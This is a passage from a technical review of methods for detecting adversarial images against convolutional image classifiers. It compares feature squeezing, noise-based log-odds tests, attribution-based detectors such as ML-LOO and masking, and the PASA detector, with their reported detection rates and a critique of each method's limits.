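|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 85% | 0.86 | 21% |
| BIM | No | 95% | 0.37 | 55% |
| DeepFool | No | 73% | 0.24 | 77% |
| CW, L-infinity version | Yes | 98% | 0.45–0.53 | 98–100% |
| CW, L2 version | Yes | 97–98% | 0.29–0.36 | 100% |
| CW, L0 version | Yes | 98% | 2.1–2.5 | 98–100% |
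| JSMA | Yes | 40–43% | 5.0–5.5 | 84–89% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 change that produces any wrong label, and JSMA changes a small number of influential pixels. The ranges cover two choices of target class. Each detection rate comes from only about 50 images, so the 55% for BIM has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points.

The detector did worst on the three untargeted attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An untargeted attack can succeed with a wrong class that resembles the right one, and the squeezed image may well stay in that class. This explanation is a guess, because Xu and colleagues didn't run the same attack with and without a target. They suspect that the detector misses FGSM and BIM images because these attacks change the image more than newer ones do, but their measurements don't fit this explanation well. BIM made smaller changes than the L-infinity version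 of CW in both the L2 and L-infinity norms, yet the detector caught far fewer of its images. High confidence doesn't explain the misses either, since the CW images had the highest confidence and were among the easiest to catch.

The CW results also show a limit of the noise model in the previous section. At 98% confidence, the wrong class leads by at least 3.9 logits, yet squeezing still undid the attack. Unlike random noise, a filter systematically removes fine patterns. The attack's changes are largely a fine pattern, so a filter can erase them even when random noise of the same size would cancel out.

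The detector is likely to miss images that stay misclassified after squeezing. If the wrong label survives with high confidence, the two sets of probabilities are almost the same and the score is close to 0, like that of a benign image. After 2×2 median filtering, a larger share of FGSM images than L2 CW images stayed misclassified. The filter raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to between 83% and 87% on the L2 CW images, but only from 15% to 38% on the FGSM images.

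### The direction in which noise moves the logits

The feature squeezing score measures how much the prediction changes, but not which classes gain probability. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that uses the direction of that change. The idea is that noise should partly undo an attack, moving an adversarial image back towards its original class.

Let $y$ be the predicted class and $z$ any other class. The log-odds of $z$ against $y$ are the difference between their logits, $Z_z(x) - Z_y(x)$, which is negative as long as $y$ is the prediction. For noise $\eta$, the detector computes how much the log-odds change:

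$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[Z_z(x+\eta) - Z_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[Z_z(x) - Z_y(x)\big]$$

A positive value means that the noise helped $z$ at the expense of $y$. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the same change may be normal for cat and dog but unusual for cat and ship. Roth and colleagues correct for this with the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ of the change, which they measure on benign training images of class $y$ over many noise draws. The statistic is the standardised change, averaged over the noise:

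$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g_{y,z}(x,\eta)\big] - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}$$

Each pair of classes has its own threshold $\tau_{y,z}$, and the detector flags the image if at least one rival class reaches its threshold:

$$\max_{z \ne y}\big\{\bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\big\} \ge 0$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the classifier labels an image "cat":

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
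|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for the incoming image | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Average logit over the noisy copies | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Change in log-odds against cat | | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Mean change on benign cat images | | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Standard deviation on benign cat images | | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Standardised change | | 3.25 | 0.8 |
| Threshold | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Dog exceeds its threshold by 1.75, so the detector flags the image and estimates that its original class was dog. Cat still has the highest average logit under noise, so a detector that flags an image only when its label changes could easily miss this one.

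Roth and colleagues saw the same thing in real networks. As they added noise to adversarial images, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other class, but it never became the highest. Adding noise was therefore a poor way to recover the original label, although the change in probabilities it caused was a good sign of an attack. They also trained a small classifier to infer the original class from the standardised changes. With this correction, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 classified 92.7% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 2.6% without it.

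The drift is small relative to the noise in any single measurement, so the detector needs many copies. Roth and colleagues drew 256 for each combination of noise type (uniform, Gaussian or Bernoulli) and noise strength, which reduces the random error in the average to a sixteenth of the spread between single copies. They tested the image separately under each noise type and took a majority vote. They report that using only the best combination, with fewer copies, worked almost as well and was about ten times faster.

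Averaging also makes the detector measure the curvature of the log-odds instead of their slope. In a linear model, symmetric noise changes the log-odds by zero on average, however steep the model is, so a nonzero average means the network is curved. For a smooth network and weak Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, the average change is approximately $s^2/2$ times the sum of the second derivatives of the log-odds with respect to each pixel. A large lead for the wrong class therefore doesn't necessarily hide an image from this test, as it can from a test based on label flips.

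Roth and colleagues checked whether adversarial and benign images differed only in their distance from the decision boundary. The average L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for benign ones. Since the adversarial images were slightly further away, the detector can't have caught them for being unusually close. They propose instead that an attack finds a narrow cone in which the classifier predicts the wrong class, surrounded by the region of the original class. Most random steps then lead back towards the original class. Their plots of the classifier's output around adversarial images show such a shape.

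The main test used PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the detector caught 93.8% to 99.1% of adversarial images, with false positive rates (FPRs) between 0.2% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, it caught 99.6% to 99.9%, with FPRs between 0.3% and 1.9%. Varying the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference. On one CIFAR-10 network, the detector also caught 96.1% of images from an L2 version of PGD, with an FPR of 1.0%, and 91.6% of images from the L2 version of CW, with an FPR of 4.8%.

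These figures are much better than those for feature squeezing, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Roth and colleagues compare their 99% against PGD on CIFAR-10 with 55% for feature squeezing, which was measured on a different network and on BIM images with an average L-infinity change of 0.008 (about 2/255), a quarter of the limit they used. They found that their detector caught stronger attacks more easily, so the larger limit probably helped them.

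The test is only partly independent of the attack, though Roth and colleagues describe it as independent. The means and standard deviations come from benign images, but they tuned the thresholds on a held-out set of benign and adversarial images, choosing the values that caught the most attacks at the permitted FPR. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, each with its own threshold to tune. They suggest that calibrating the detector on L-infinity attacks may explain their weaker result on CW.

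The test probably misses images that noise doesn't push in any particular direction. These could include images deep inside a broad region of the wrong class, where the original class is no longer nearby. Roth and colleagues chose the smallest perturbation limit at which nearly all attacks succeeded, so their main results don't cover images pushed much further in. Very weak attacks are also a problem, because they leave the image close to where it started and produce less drift. An attacker who knows the detector can also search for images that stay misclassified under noise.

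### Stable under noise but close to a boundary

An attacker can make an image stable under noise by pushing it further into the wrong class, but that also moves it further from the decision boundary. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, used this side effect as a second test. They argue that random noise rarely changes a benign image's label, but an attack can change it with a tiny, carefully chosen perturbation. This is because the boundary is close to the image, but only in directions that random noise almost never takes.

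For their first criterion, the detector adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image and measures the L1 change in the probabilities, $\Delta$. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for ImageNet and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The second criterion tests how close the image is to the decision boundary. The detector runs its own PGD attack on the image and counts the steps until the label changes, once towards a chosen wrong class ($K_t$) and once towards any other class ($K_u$).

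The decision rule in the original paper is

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \Delta > t_1 \;\text{ or }\; K_t > t_2 \;\text{ or }\; K_u > t_3$$

where $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ are thresholds. One failure is enough, and all three measurements count as suspicious when they are large. An image that is hard to attack is therefore suspicious, which may seem backwards.

Some other detectors use the opposite rule. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, describe several that also attack the incoming input again but flag it if the label changes too easily. One of them, Attack as Defense, counts the steps needed to change the label, much as Yu and colleagues do. That rule suits attacks that stop just past the boundary, while Yu and colleagues' rule suits attacks that push the image deep into the wrong class. They use the noise test for images near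 the boundary.

The linear example from the previous section shows why an image that passes one criterion tends to fail the other. With 3,072 equal weights and a gradient norm of 5, an L-infinity step of 0.001 changes the margin by about 0.28 logits. A benign image with a margin of 1 needs 4 steps to change its label, and noise flips it 2.3% of the time. An adversarial image with a margin of 0.1 needs 1 step, but noise flips its label 42% of the time, so it fails the noise test. Noise practically never flips the label of an image with a margin of 10, but the attack needs 37 steps, so the image fails the step-count test.

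However, in the linear model an attacker could stop at a margin of 1, where the adversarial image would look just like the benign one and pass both tests. The detector therefore depends on the surroundings of adversarial and benign images differing in real networks, even at the same margin. Yu and colleagues offer evidence for this from ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images so that the wrong class had the same probability that the right class had had before. The noise test separated these images from benign ones, but the step count $K_t$ did not. When they changed the attack to also minimise $\Delta$, the noise test stopped working, but $K_t$ rose well above its benign level.

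A highly confident prediction can also be unstable under noise. Yu and colleagues expected the noise test to catch an attack more easily if it drove the wrong class close to 100%, because this would increase $\Delta$. In the linear model, a higher margin makes a flip less likely only if the steepness stays the same. If the attack reaches an input where the margin is five times as large and the network is ten times as steep, noise flips the label more often than before.

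Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, Yu and colleagues measured these detection rates on ImageNet with a ResNet-101 network, at an FPR of 5%:

| Attack | L-infinity limit | Feature squeezing | Noise and step count combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 66.9% | 97.6% |
| CW | 0.03 | 30.4% | 98.1% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 57.2% | 89.6% |
| CW | 0.1 | 1.4% | 57.0% |

Feature squeezing caught 91.5% to 100% of CW images in its own ImageNet test, but only 1.4% of those in the last row. The two tests used different networks, but the attacks also differed. Xu and colleagues used versions of CW that search for a small change. Yu and colleagues used the CW loss within a fixed limit, which they note takes the images much further past the boundary. A limit of 0.1, about 25/255, often causes visible distortion. These results are good evidence that a detector that flags large changes in the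 probabilities misses images deep inside the wrong class.

The second criterion should catch exactly those images, so the combined rate of 57% is lower than expected. Yu and colleagues report only the combined rate for this experiment, so it is unclear which part of the detector failed. One possible reason for the low rate is that the three tests must together stay within one false-alarm limit. If each test independently flagged 5% of benign images, the detector would flag about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each test could flag only about 1.7%, and each would then catch fewer attacks. The same trade-off applies to a detector that flags an image when either its prediction or its attribution changes too much.

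The detector works less well on CIFAR-10, where Yu and colleagues say that neither of their assumptions holds. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network, and they expect benign CIFAR-10 images to lie relatively further from the boundary. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold. The detector is also slow, because the two step counts together took almost 5 seconds for a benign ImageNet image, compared with 0.07 seconds for the noise test.

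### AEGIS and the use of instability in 2026

A more recent detector, *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), combines prediction instability with other signals. It was tested mainly on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 images in 200 classes, with a ResNet-18 classifier. AEGIS makes ten random variations of each incoming image, using flips, small geometric distortions, changes in brightness, blur, masks and JPEG compression, and then computes five numbers. Two measure how often the predicted label changes or differs from the majority, and a third measures the average uncertainty of the predictions. The other two measure how similar the activations in the early and middle layers remain, so they reflect the network's internal state rather than its predictions or attributions.

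A small network turns the five numbers into a verdict and an estimate of its own uncertainty. AEGIS also includes a separate supervised network, which Boughdiri and colleagues trained to recognise benign images and five kinds of attack directly from the pixels. Its training data included the same kinds of attack as the main test.

The AUC was 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD. It was lower for attacks that don't make small changes to every pixel: 0.910 for adversarial patches, which alter one region strongly, 0.894 for changes to texture or context, and 0.883 for geometric distortions. It was 0.865 for a combination of PGD with rotation and scaling, which was absent from the training data. Boughdiri and colleagues also mention AUCs of about 0.84 to 0.86 for several other unseen attacks, including CW and DeepFool.

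The best evidence of what instability contributes comes from a test that removed one component at a time. The full system had an AUC of 0.921. Without the five instability measurements it fell to 0.887, and without the network that recognises attack types it fell to 0.875. Instability therefore added about 0.03 to the AUC of a system that already had other sources of information. This gain is weak evidence of how well instability would do alone, and it can't be compared directly with the detection rates of the older designs.

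Boughdiri and colleagues also leave unclear whether the final network saw adversarial images during training. They write that they trained it only on benign images, but they also describe it as sorting inputs into six categories, five of which are attacks. A network can't ordinarily learn to tell five kinds of attack apart without seeing examples of them. If it did see adversarial images, the AUC for known attacks would be weaker evidence of how well the method detects new ones.

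None of the experiments with these four detectors used a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Boughdiri and colleagues tested whether AEGIS caught attacks they created on two other networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but both are convolutional. The cones that Roth and colleagues describe and the nearby boundaries that Yu and colleagues rely on were observed in particular trained networks, so transformers may not have them.

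### What the detection rates leave open about explanations

A detector's detection rate limits how much attributions could improve it. The log-odds test caught 99.1% of PGD images on the CIFAR-10 network where it performed best, so adding attributions could raise detection by at most 0.9 percentage points at the same false positive rate. Feature squeezing missed 79% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10, so attributions could improve it by far more.

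The rates can't show whether attributions would improve detection. When squeezing hardly changes an image's probabilities, the prediction score is the same whether the attributions are also stable or change a lot, as they did in the earlier examples where two effects cancelled out.

For the images that these detectors catch, the completeness bound gives only the minimum amount that attributions must move. In the cat and dog example, an IG attribution for the log-odds, with a fixed baseline, would have to move by at least 1.5 on average. None of the four detectors measures how far attributions move on benign images, so their results can't show whether that would be unusual. Yu and colleagues compute gradients with respect to the pixels, which many attribution methods use, but only to take the next attack step, not to compare copies of an image.

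## Experiments that use feature attributions

Most detectors that use attributions look for anomalous attributions and don't measure stability. A smaller group uses attributions only to choose what to perturb. The main designs date from 2018 to 2021, and all the tests described here used convolutional image classifiers.

### ML-LOO and the spread of leave-one-out scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, compute leave-one-out scores from the probability of the predicted class $c$:

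$$\phi_i(x) = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ masked, for example set to 0. These scores were more spread out on CIFAR-10 images from the CW attack than on the original images. Yang and colleagues measure the spread with the interquartile range (IQR), the 75th percentile minus the 25th. If a quarter of the scores lie below −0.001 and a quarter lie above 0.002, the IQR is 0.003. The simplest version of the detector flags an image if the IQR of its scores is above a threshold.

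The interquartile range (IQR) of leave-one-out scores is used to detect anomalous attributions, but each score is the change in a prediction when one input value is removed. The IQR therefore probably captures some of the same information as prediction sensitivity, at least when sensitivity is measured by masking a very small part of the input.

The IQR also depends heavily on confidence. In a two-class model, a small change in the margin changes the leading probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0.1 logits, 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Suppose that masking a pixel moves the margin equally in all three cases, and that a benign image has a margin of 5. An adversarial image just past the boundary, with a margin of 0.1, then has an IQR nearly 40 times as large as the benign image's, while an adversarial image with a margin of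 10 has an IQR about 1/150 as large. A detector that flags large values would miss the image with a margin of 10. Yang and colleagues report that the IQR at the output stops working when the attacker varies the confidence.

Their solution is to look inside the network. Every masked copy passes through the hidden layers anyway, so the same runs also give leave-one-out scores for any hidden neuron $n$, whose activation is $f_n$:

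$$\phi_{n,i}(x) = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$$

They argue that an adversarial image drifts away from its original gradually from layer to layer, so the middle layers may still contain signs of uncertainty when the output is confident. Using these layers might also help for a simpler reason, which is that hidden activations haven't gone through softmax and so can still vary when the final probability is near 100%. A logistic regression trained on benign and adversarial images combines the spreads for the neurons into one score. The hidden layers need no extra runs, but leave-one-out already needs 3,072 runs to mask every value of a CIFAR-10 image separately.

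For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. These are the results for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.995 | 86% | 98% |
| PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 98% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 99% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.997 | 92% | 99% |
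| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 82% |

The Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's decisions, without gradients, so the detector doesn't depend on the attacker having used gradients.

Detection was much harder on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With a DenseNet classifier, ML-LOO caught only 7% of CW images, 21% of PGD images and 31% of FGSM images at 1% FPR, although its AUC for these attacks was still between 0.958 and 0.974. ML-LOO was not always the best detector, although Yang and colleagues write that it beat three others on every L2 and L-infinity attack. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, at 5% FPR, it caught 82% of DeepFool images, while a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance caught 95%. That detector measures how far an image's hidden activations lie from those typical of each class.

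### Confidence levels and unfamiliar attacks

To test the extension to hidden layers, Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on images of mixed confidence. For CW they drew $\kappa$ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, and for PGD they drew $\epsilon$ from 1/255 to 8/255. They then tested low, high and mixed confidence separately, again on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
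| CW, $\kappa = 0$ | 0.711 | 21% |
| CW, mixed | 0.840 | 42% |
| CW, $\kappa = 50$ | 0.988 | 94% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 0.767 | 23% |
| PGD, mixed | 0.953 | 77% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 0.996 | 98% |

The hidden layers make high-confidence images detectable. The result for low-confidence images is surprising, because a detector based on spread should catch them easily.

The training data are the likely cause. The CW images with $\kappa = 0$ appear to be the same as in the previous table, because KD+BU, one of the comparison detectors, has identical results on both sets. ML-LOO caught 98% of these images after training on the same attack, but only 21% after training on images of mixed confidence. Mixed training may hurt because logistic regression gives each neuron's spread one fixed weight. If adversarial images have an unusually large spread at low confidence and an unusually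 small one at high confidence, a single set of weights may not suit both, though this explanation is a guess.

Training on one attack and testing on another gave similarly uneven results. After training on CW alone, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.992 for DeepFool, 0.994 for the Boundary Attack and 0.984 for JSMA, all of which search for small changes. For FGSM the AUC fell to 0.796, and detection at 5% FPR fell from 99% to 14%, below all three comparison detectors. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that detectors trained on CW can recognise unknown attacks holds for attacks that resemble CW, but not for FGSM.

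Yang and colleagues also tested the IQR of IG attributions on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, CW and JSMA attacks. It separated adversarial from benign images less well than the IQR of leave-one-out scores, so a good result with one attribution method doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

### Classifiers trained on SHAP values

Two other designs train a second model to recognize adversarial attributions instead of using a summary statistic. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer instead of for the pixels. Each neuron gets one value per class. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image has a "signature" of 640 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the signatures of about 19,500 benign and 10,100 adversarial images.

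Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When they left one combination of attack and distance norm out of the training data and tested on it, the AUCs were 0.965 and 0.973. This test was easier than ML-LOO's transfer from CW to FGSM, which gave far worse results. Fidel and colleagues' detector had trained on many attacks instead of one, and its training data could still include the left-out attack under another norm.

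It isn't clear how much SHAP contributes to these results. The logits are weighted sums of the activations in the second-to-last layer. If the SHAP values are for logits, each one is a weight multiplied by the difference between the neuron's activation and its average on reference images. Even if they are for probabilities, all 640 values in the signature are calculated from 64 activations. The signature may be easier to learn from, but it can't contain more information about the image than the activations do. Fidel and colleagues didn't train a detector on the activations alone, which would have shown whether the explanation step improves detection.

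Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, computed pixel attributions with a combination of SHAP and IG for 10,000 pairs of benign and adversarial ImageNet images. They trained ordinary classifiers on the attributions, holding out 20% of the pairs for testing. Logistic regression was about 99% accurate and a random forest about 99.8%, whether the attack was untargeted, aimed at a random class or aimed at the second most likely class. All three attacks were versions of BIM with $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the accuracy may reflect traces of one algorithm at one strength.

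Saito and Wang also found a difference between adversarial and benign images that is hard to reconcile with ML-LOO. Across 1,000 test images, their attributions had larger absolute values on the benign images, whereas Yang and colleagues found that attribution scores had a larger spread on adversarial images. The choice of attack could explain this, since CW often stops near the decision boundary and BIM continues past it. In the example that Saito and Wang show, the classifier is 99.21% confident that an altered image of an elephant shows a ping-pong ball. But the experiments also used different networks, images and attribution methods, so the results don't show which difference is responsible. Whatever the cause, a detector can't assume that adversarial attributions are always larger or always smaller.

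### Masking the highest-ranked features

If a prediction depends on a few pixels, removing those pixels should change it. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a test. They compute an IG attribution and rank the pixels with positive scores. They set the highest-ranked pixels to their baseline values and run the classifier again. If the label stays the same, they mask more of the ranked pixels until the label changes or none are left. A label that changes after very little masking is a sign of an attack.

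For a linear model, completeness gives the exact point at which the label changes. If IG explains the margin $m$, masking a set of pixels $S$ lowers the margin by the sum of their attributions, so the label flips when

$$\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) > m$$

In the linear example from the first section, the output was 5 and the attributions were 6 and −2. Masking the first feature lowers the output to −1, so if the output is a margin, the label flips. The test therefore detects both a small margin and attributions concentrated on a few pixels.

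Jha and colleagues also state a theorem that if masking some of the top-ranked features changes the label, then masking all of them does too. The detector would then only have to try the largest mask. The theorem assumes that the output falls steadily as features with positive attributions are masked, which isn't true of networks in general. For example, take the margin $0.5 + 0.5x_1 - x_2 + 3x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$. IG gives 2 to the first feature and 0.5 to the second. Masking the first lowers the margin from 3 to −0.5 and changes the label, but masking both raises it to 0.5 and restores the label. Their algorithm avoids this problem by increasing the mask step by step.

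The table gives the share of labels that changed:

| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| CW | 53% | 97% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| Adversarial patches | – | 98–99.7% |

The range for FGSM covers three attack strengths. The row for benign images shows the false positive rate, which is very high. Some labels may have changed only because masked images are unlike the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. Smaller masks lower the false positive rate to 6% on MNIST (top 10% masked) and 18% on ImageNet (top 0.1% masked), but Jha and colleagues report exact detection rates only for the larger masks.

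On ImageNet, among the attacks that spread small changes over the image, the test worked best against DeepFool and CW. Both search for small changes and tend to stop near the decision boundary, so a small margin alone could explain these results. On MNIST, however, CW was the hardest attack to detect. A higher $\kappa$ on MNIST could be one reason, but Jha and colleagues don't give its value.

Adversarial patches are visible, so they only loosely fit the definition of an adversarial input. An attacker can print a patch and place it in a scene. Jha and colleagues applied each of three patches to 1,000 ImageNet images. A banana patch fooled the classifier on 347 images, a toaster patch on 376, and a baseball patch, made with a method called LaVAN, on 747. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels by attribution changed the label on 99.71%, 98.14% and 99.20% of those fooling images, respectively.

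The attribution maps suggest why. Most of the masked pixels lay inside the patch, and removing a small part of it was enough. Masking 0.4% of a 299×299 image, the standard size for this network, removes about 360 pixels, while the baseball patch covered 2,500. For patches, then, the attributions are highest in the altered region. Jha and colleagues also found that smaller patches were easier to detect, because their attributions are more concentrated.

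They believe that ordinary attacks create a similar concentration, with a few pixels responsible for the wrong label. The evidence for this is weaker, since a small margin would also make labels change. In the ImageNet heat maps from Bhusal and colleagues, positive attributions are spread over more pixels in adversarial images, which suggests the opposite.

### Two signals in sequence

Masking uses an input's feature attributions to choose which features to mask, then counts how often the predicted label changes. Jha and colleagues call the result "attribution sensitivity", but they compute the attributions only once. In this report's terms, the method measures prediction sensitivity, using perturbations chosen separately for each input.

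Only the ranking of the attributions affects the outcome. Two images with the same top-ranked pixels get the same mask, even if the scores on one are a hundred times larger. The detector computes only one attribution per image, so it can't detect whether a little noise would completely rearrange that attribution. The test also gives only one result per image, so it can't show whether the two signals would have flagged the same images if used separately.

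An adaptive mask may still be a better probe than a fixed one. The obvious check is to mask equally many random pixels, but Jha and colleagues report no such comparison. The closest later design is a detector that masks without any explanation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slide a dark square over the whole image and average the entropy of the predictions over the $n$ positions of the square:

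$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ when the square is at position $i$. A high value means the classifier is uncertain about the masked copies. On CIFAR-10, across several classifiers and nine attacks, the detector's accuracy was above 62% in most cases and peaked at 96.5%.

These accuracies can't be compared with the label changes that Jha and colleagues counted, because the images, networks and measures all differ. The entropy score also measures more than stability. If a two-class model gave every masked copy the same probabilities of 60% and 40%, the score would be 0.97 bits out of a possible 1, even though the prediction never changed.

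AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), an older detector that Guanhong Tao and colleagues built in 2018 for face recognition, applies the same sequence to neurons. It identifies neurons linked to features that people recognise, such as the eyes and nose, strengthens them, weakens the others, and flags the image if the predicted identity changes. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) retested it.

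With the default strengthening parameter $\beta = 60$, AmI detected 19% of images from one patch attack, compared with the published 97%, and 66% of FGSM images, compared with 91%. Ma and Ye could reproduce the published figures only by choosing a different $\beta$ for most of the attacks, for example 8 for the patches and 12 for FGSM. The original test set contained no benign images, so a setting that flagged too many images would not have scored worse.

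Ma and Ye ran AmI with $\beta = 5$ on 6,705 images from a CW attack. It flagged all 1,320 images that the classifier got wrong, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the classifier still labelled correctly. With $\beta = 60$, it flagged 10 of 4,251 correctly labelled images. Ma and Ye present the lower setting as an improvement because it catches three images that the default misses, but with a false positive rate of 92%, that is little evidence of better detection. The correctly labelled images aren't strictly benign, because they had been through the attack, but Ma and Ye count them as false positives. They also report that AmI's results vary with the operating system and software framework, but this evidence is weak because it comes from at most four images per case.

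### Learning from benign attributions only

ML-LOO and the SHAP classifiers are supervised detectors, but attribution-guided masking doesn't have to be supervised, because a designer could choose the mask size from benign images alone. The right size varies a lot between datasets, though. Jha and colleagues used 20% on MNIST and 0.4% on ImageNet.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, learn what normal attributions look like and flag inputs whose attributions deviate from this. Their attributions are plain gradients for the predicted class, which give one score for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. For each class, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, here to 64 numbers, and then tries to reconstruct it. Each autoencoder is trained only on benign attributions, so it learns to reconstruct those well.

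If an attack makes the classifier label a 9 as a 4, the detector passes the gradients to the autoencoder for 4. The gradients probably don't look like those of a normal 4, so the reconstruction is poor, and the detector flags the image if the error is above the threshold for that class. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM, 0.994 for PGD and 0.994 for MIM, a version of the iterative attack with momentum. The detector used the same autoencoders for all three attacks, which avoids the failure that ML-LOO had when it was trained on CW and tested on FGSM.

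However, Ko and Lim tested only MNIST, which is a favourable test. Its digits are centred on a plain background, so benign gradients within a class probably look alike. Benign attributions on photographs are likely to vary much more. In the ImageNet experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise alone rearranged the top-ranked pixels. An autoencoder might therefore reconstruct many benign attributions badly too. Bhusal and colleagues later used an unsupervised version of ML-LOO as a baseline, on photographs as well as digits.

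### Image detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer work on images has taken other approaches. *FeatureLens* (2025) detects adversarial images from statistics such as frequency and gradient features. It uses SHAP to help reduce these statistics to 37 and to explain the detector's decisions, but the detector doesn't examine explanations of the defended classifier's predictions.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) certifies how well its attributions identify the features that an attacker altered. The certified rate rises when the explanation may list more features and falls when the attacker may change more. The main tests are on text, but the method also applies to image patches. It is meant to identify which features an attacker changed, whereas a detector must first decide whether the input was changed at all.

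*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes an anomaly detector developed mainly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. With the settings from the backdoor experiments, it had an AUC of 0.982 for PGD on a CIFAR-10 network and 0.972 for AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks. The AUC was lower for FGSM (0.880) and for Square (0.888), an attack that doesn't use gradients. FGSM was also the hardest attack for Ko and Lim to detect. Single-step attacks such as FGSM may leave weaker traces than iterative ones, even though they change the pixels just as much.

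### Unusual attributions and unstable ones

These experiments show that attributions can separate adversarial from benign images. None of them measures attribution sensitivity, so they don't show whether adversarial attributions would change more or less than benign ones under a probe.

An attribution can be unusual and still be stable under noise. On an image with an adversarial patch, the attribution scores concentrate on the patch, and they might well stay there after a little noise is added. A detector that measures how concentrated the scores are would flag this image, but one that measures how much they change under noise would not. An attribution can also look normal on the image as received and then change completely under noise.

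Ko and Lim justify their method by pointing out that a small adversarial change can drastically alter an explanation, and Yang and colleagues observe something similar. But both papers compare the explanation of the original image with that of the attacked one, and a detector does not have the original. Both papers also explain whichever class the model predicts, and the attack changes that class, so part of the difference comes from explaining a different class.

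## A detector that measures both signals, tested across attack types

Bhusal and colleagues built a detector called PASA (Prediction and Attribution Sensitivity Analysis). In 2024, they tested it on six convolutional image classifiers under five attacks and compared it with four other detectors.

### How PASA works

The detector probes each image with Gaussian noise. The noise strength is the range of the image's pixel values, $\max(x) - \min(x)$, times a number called the spread. An image that contains both pure black and pure white has a range of 1, so its noise strength equals the spread. A lower-contrast image gets weaker noise at the same spread.

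Bhusal and colleagues chose a spread of 0.005 for MNIST, 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.35 for ImageNet. They call the product of range and spread the variance of the noise in one place and its standard deviation in another. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about 99 brightness levels out of 255 if the product is the variance, and about 38 if it is the standard deviation.

Even a standard deviation of 38 levels is large, giving the noise an L2 norm of about 8.3. That is nearly five times the norm of an attack that changes every pixel value by the full L-infinity limit of 8/255. Yu and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a fifteenth as much. Noise at 38 levels may well change the labels of many benign photographs, so the linear model from the theory section, which assumes small changes, is a poor predictor of what PASA measures on them.

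PASA measures the prediction sensitivity $\delta_1$ and the attribution sensitivity $\delta_2$ between the image and its noisy copy. To set it up, Bhusal and colleagues did the following for each dataset:

1. They chose a spread, added noise to 5,000 benign training images and recorded both changes for each image.
2. They looked for thresholds that gave an FPR of 1%, 5% or 10% on a separate set of benign images.
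3. They measured detection on a validation set of benign and adversarial images.
4. They raised the spread, repeated the process, and kept the spread and thresholds that detected best.

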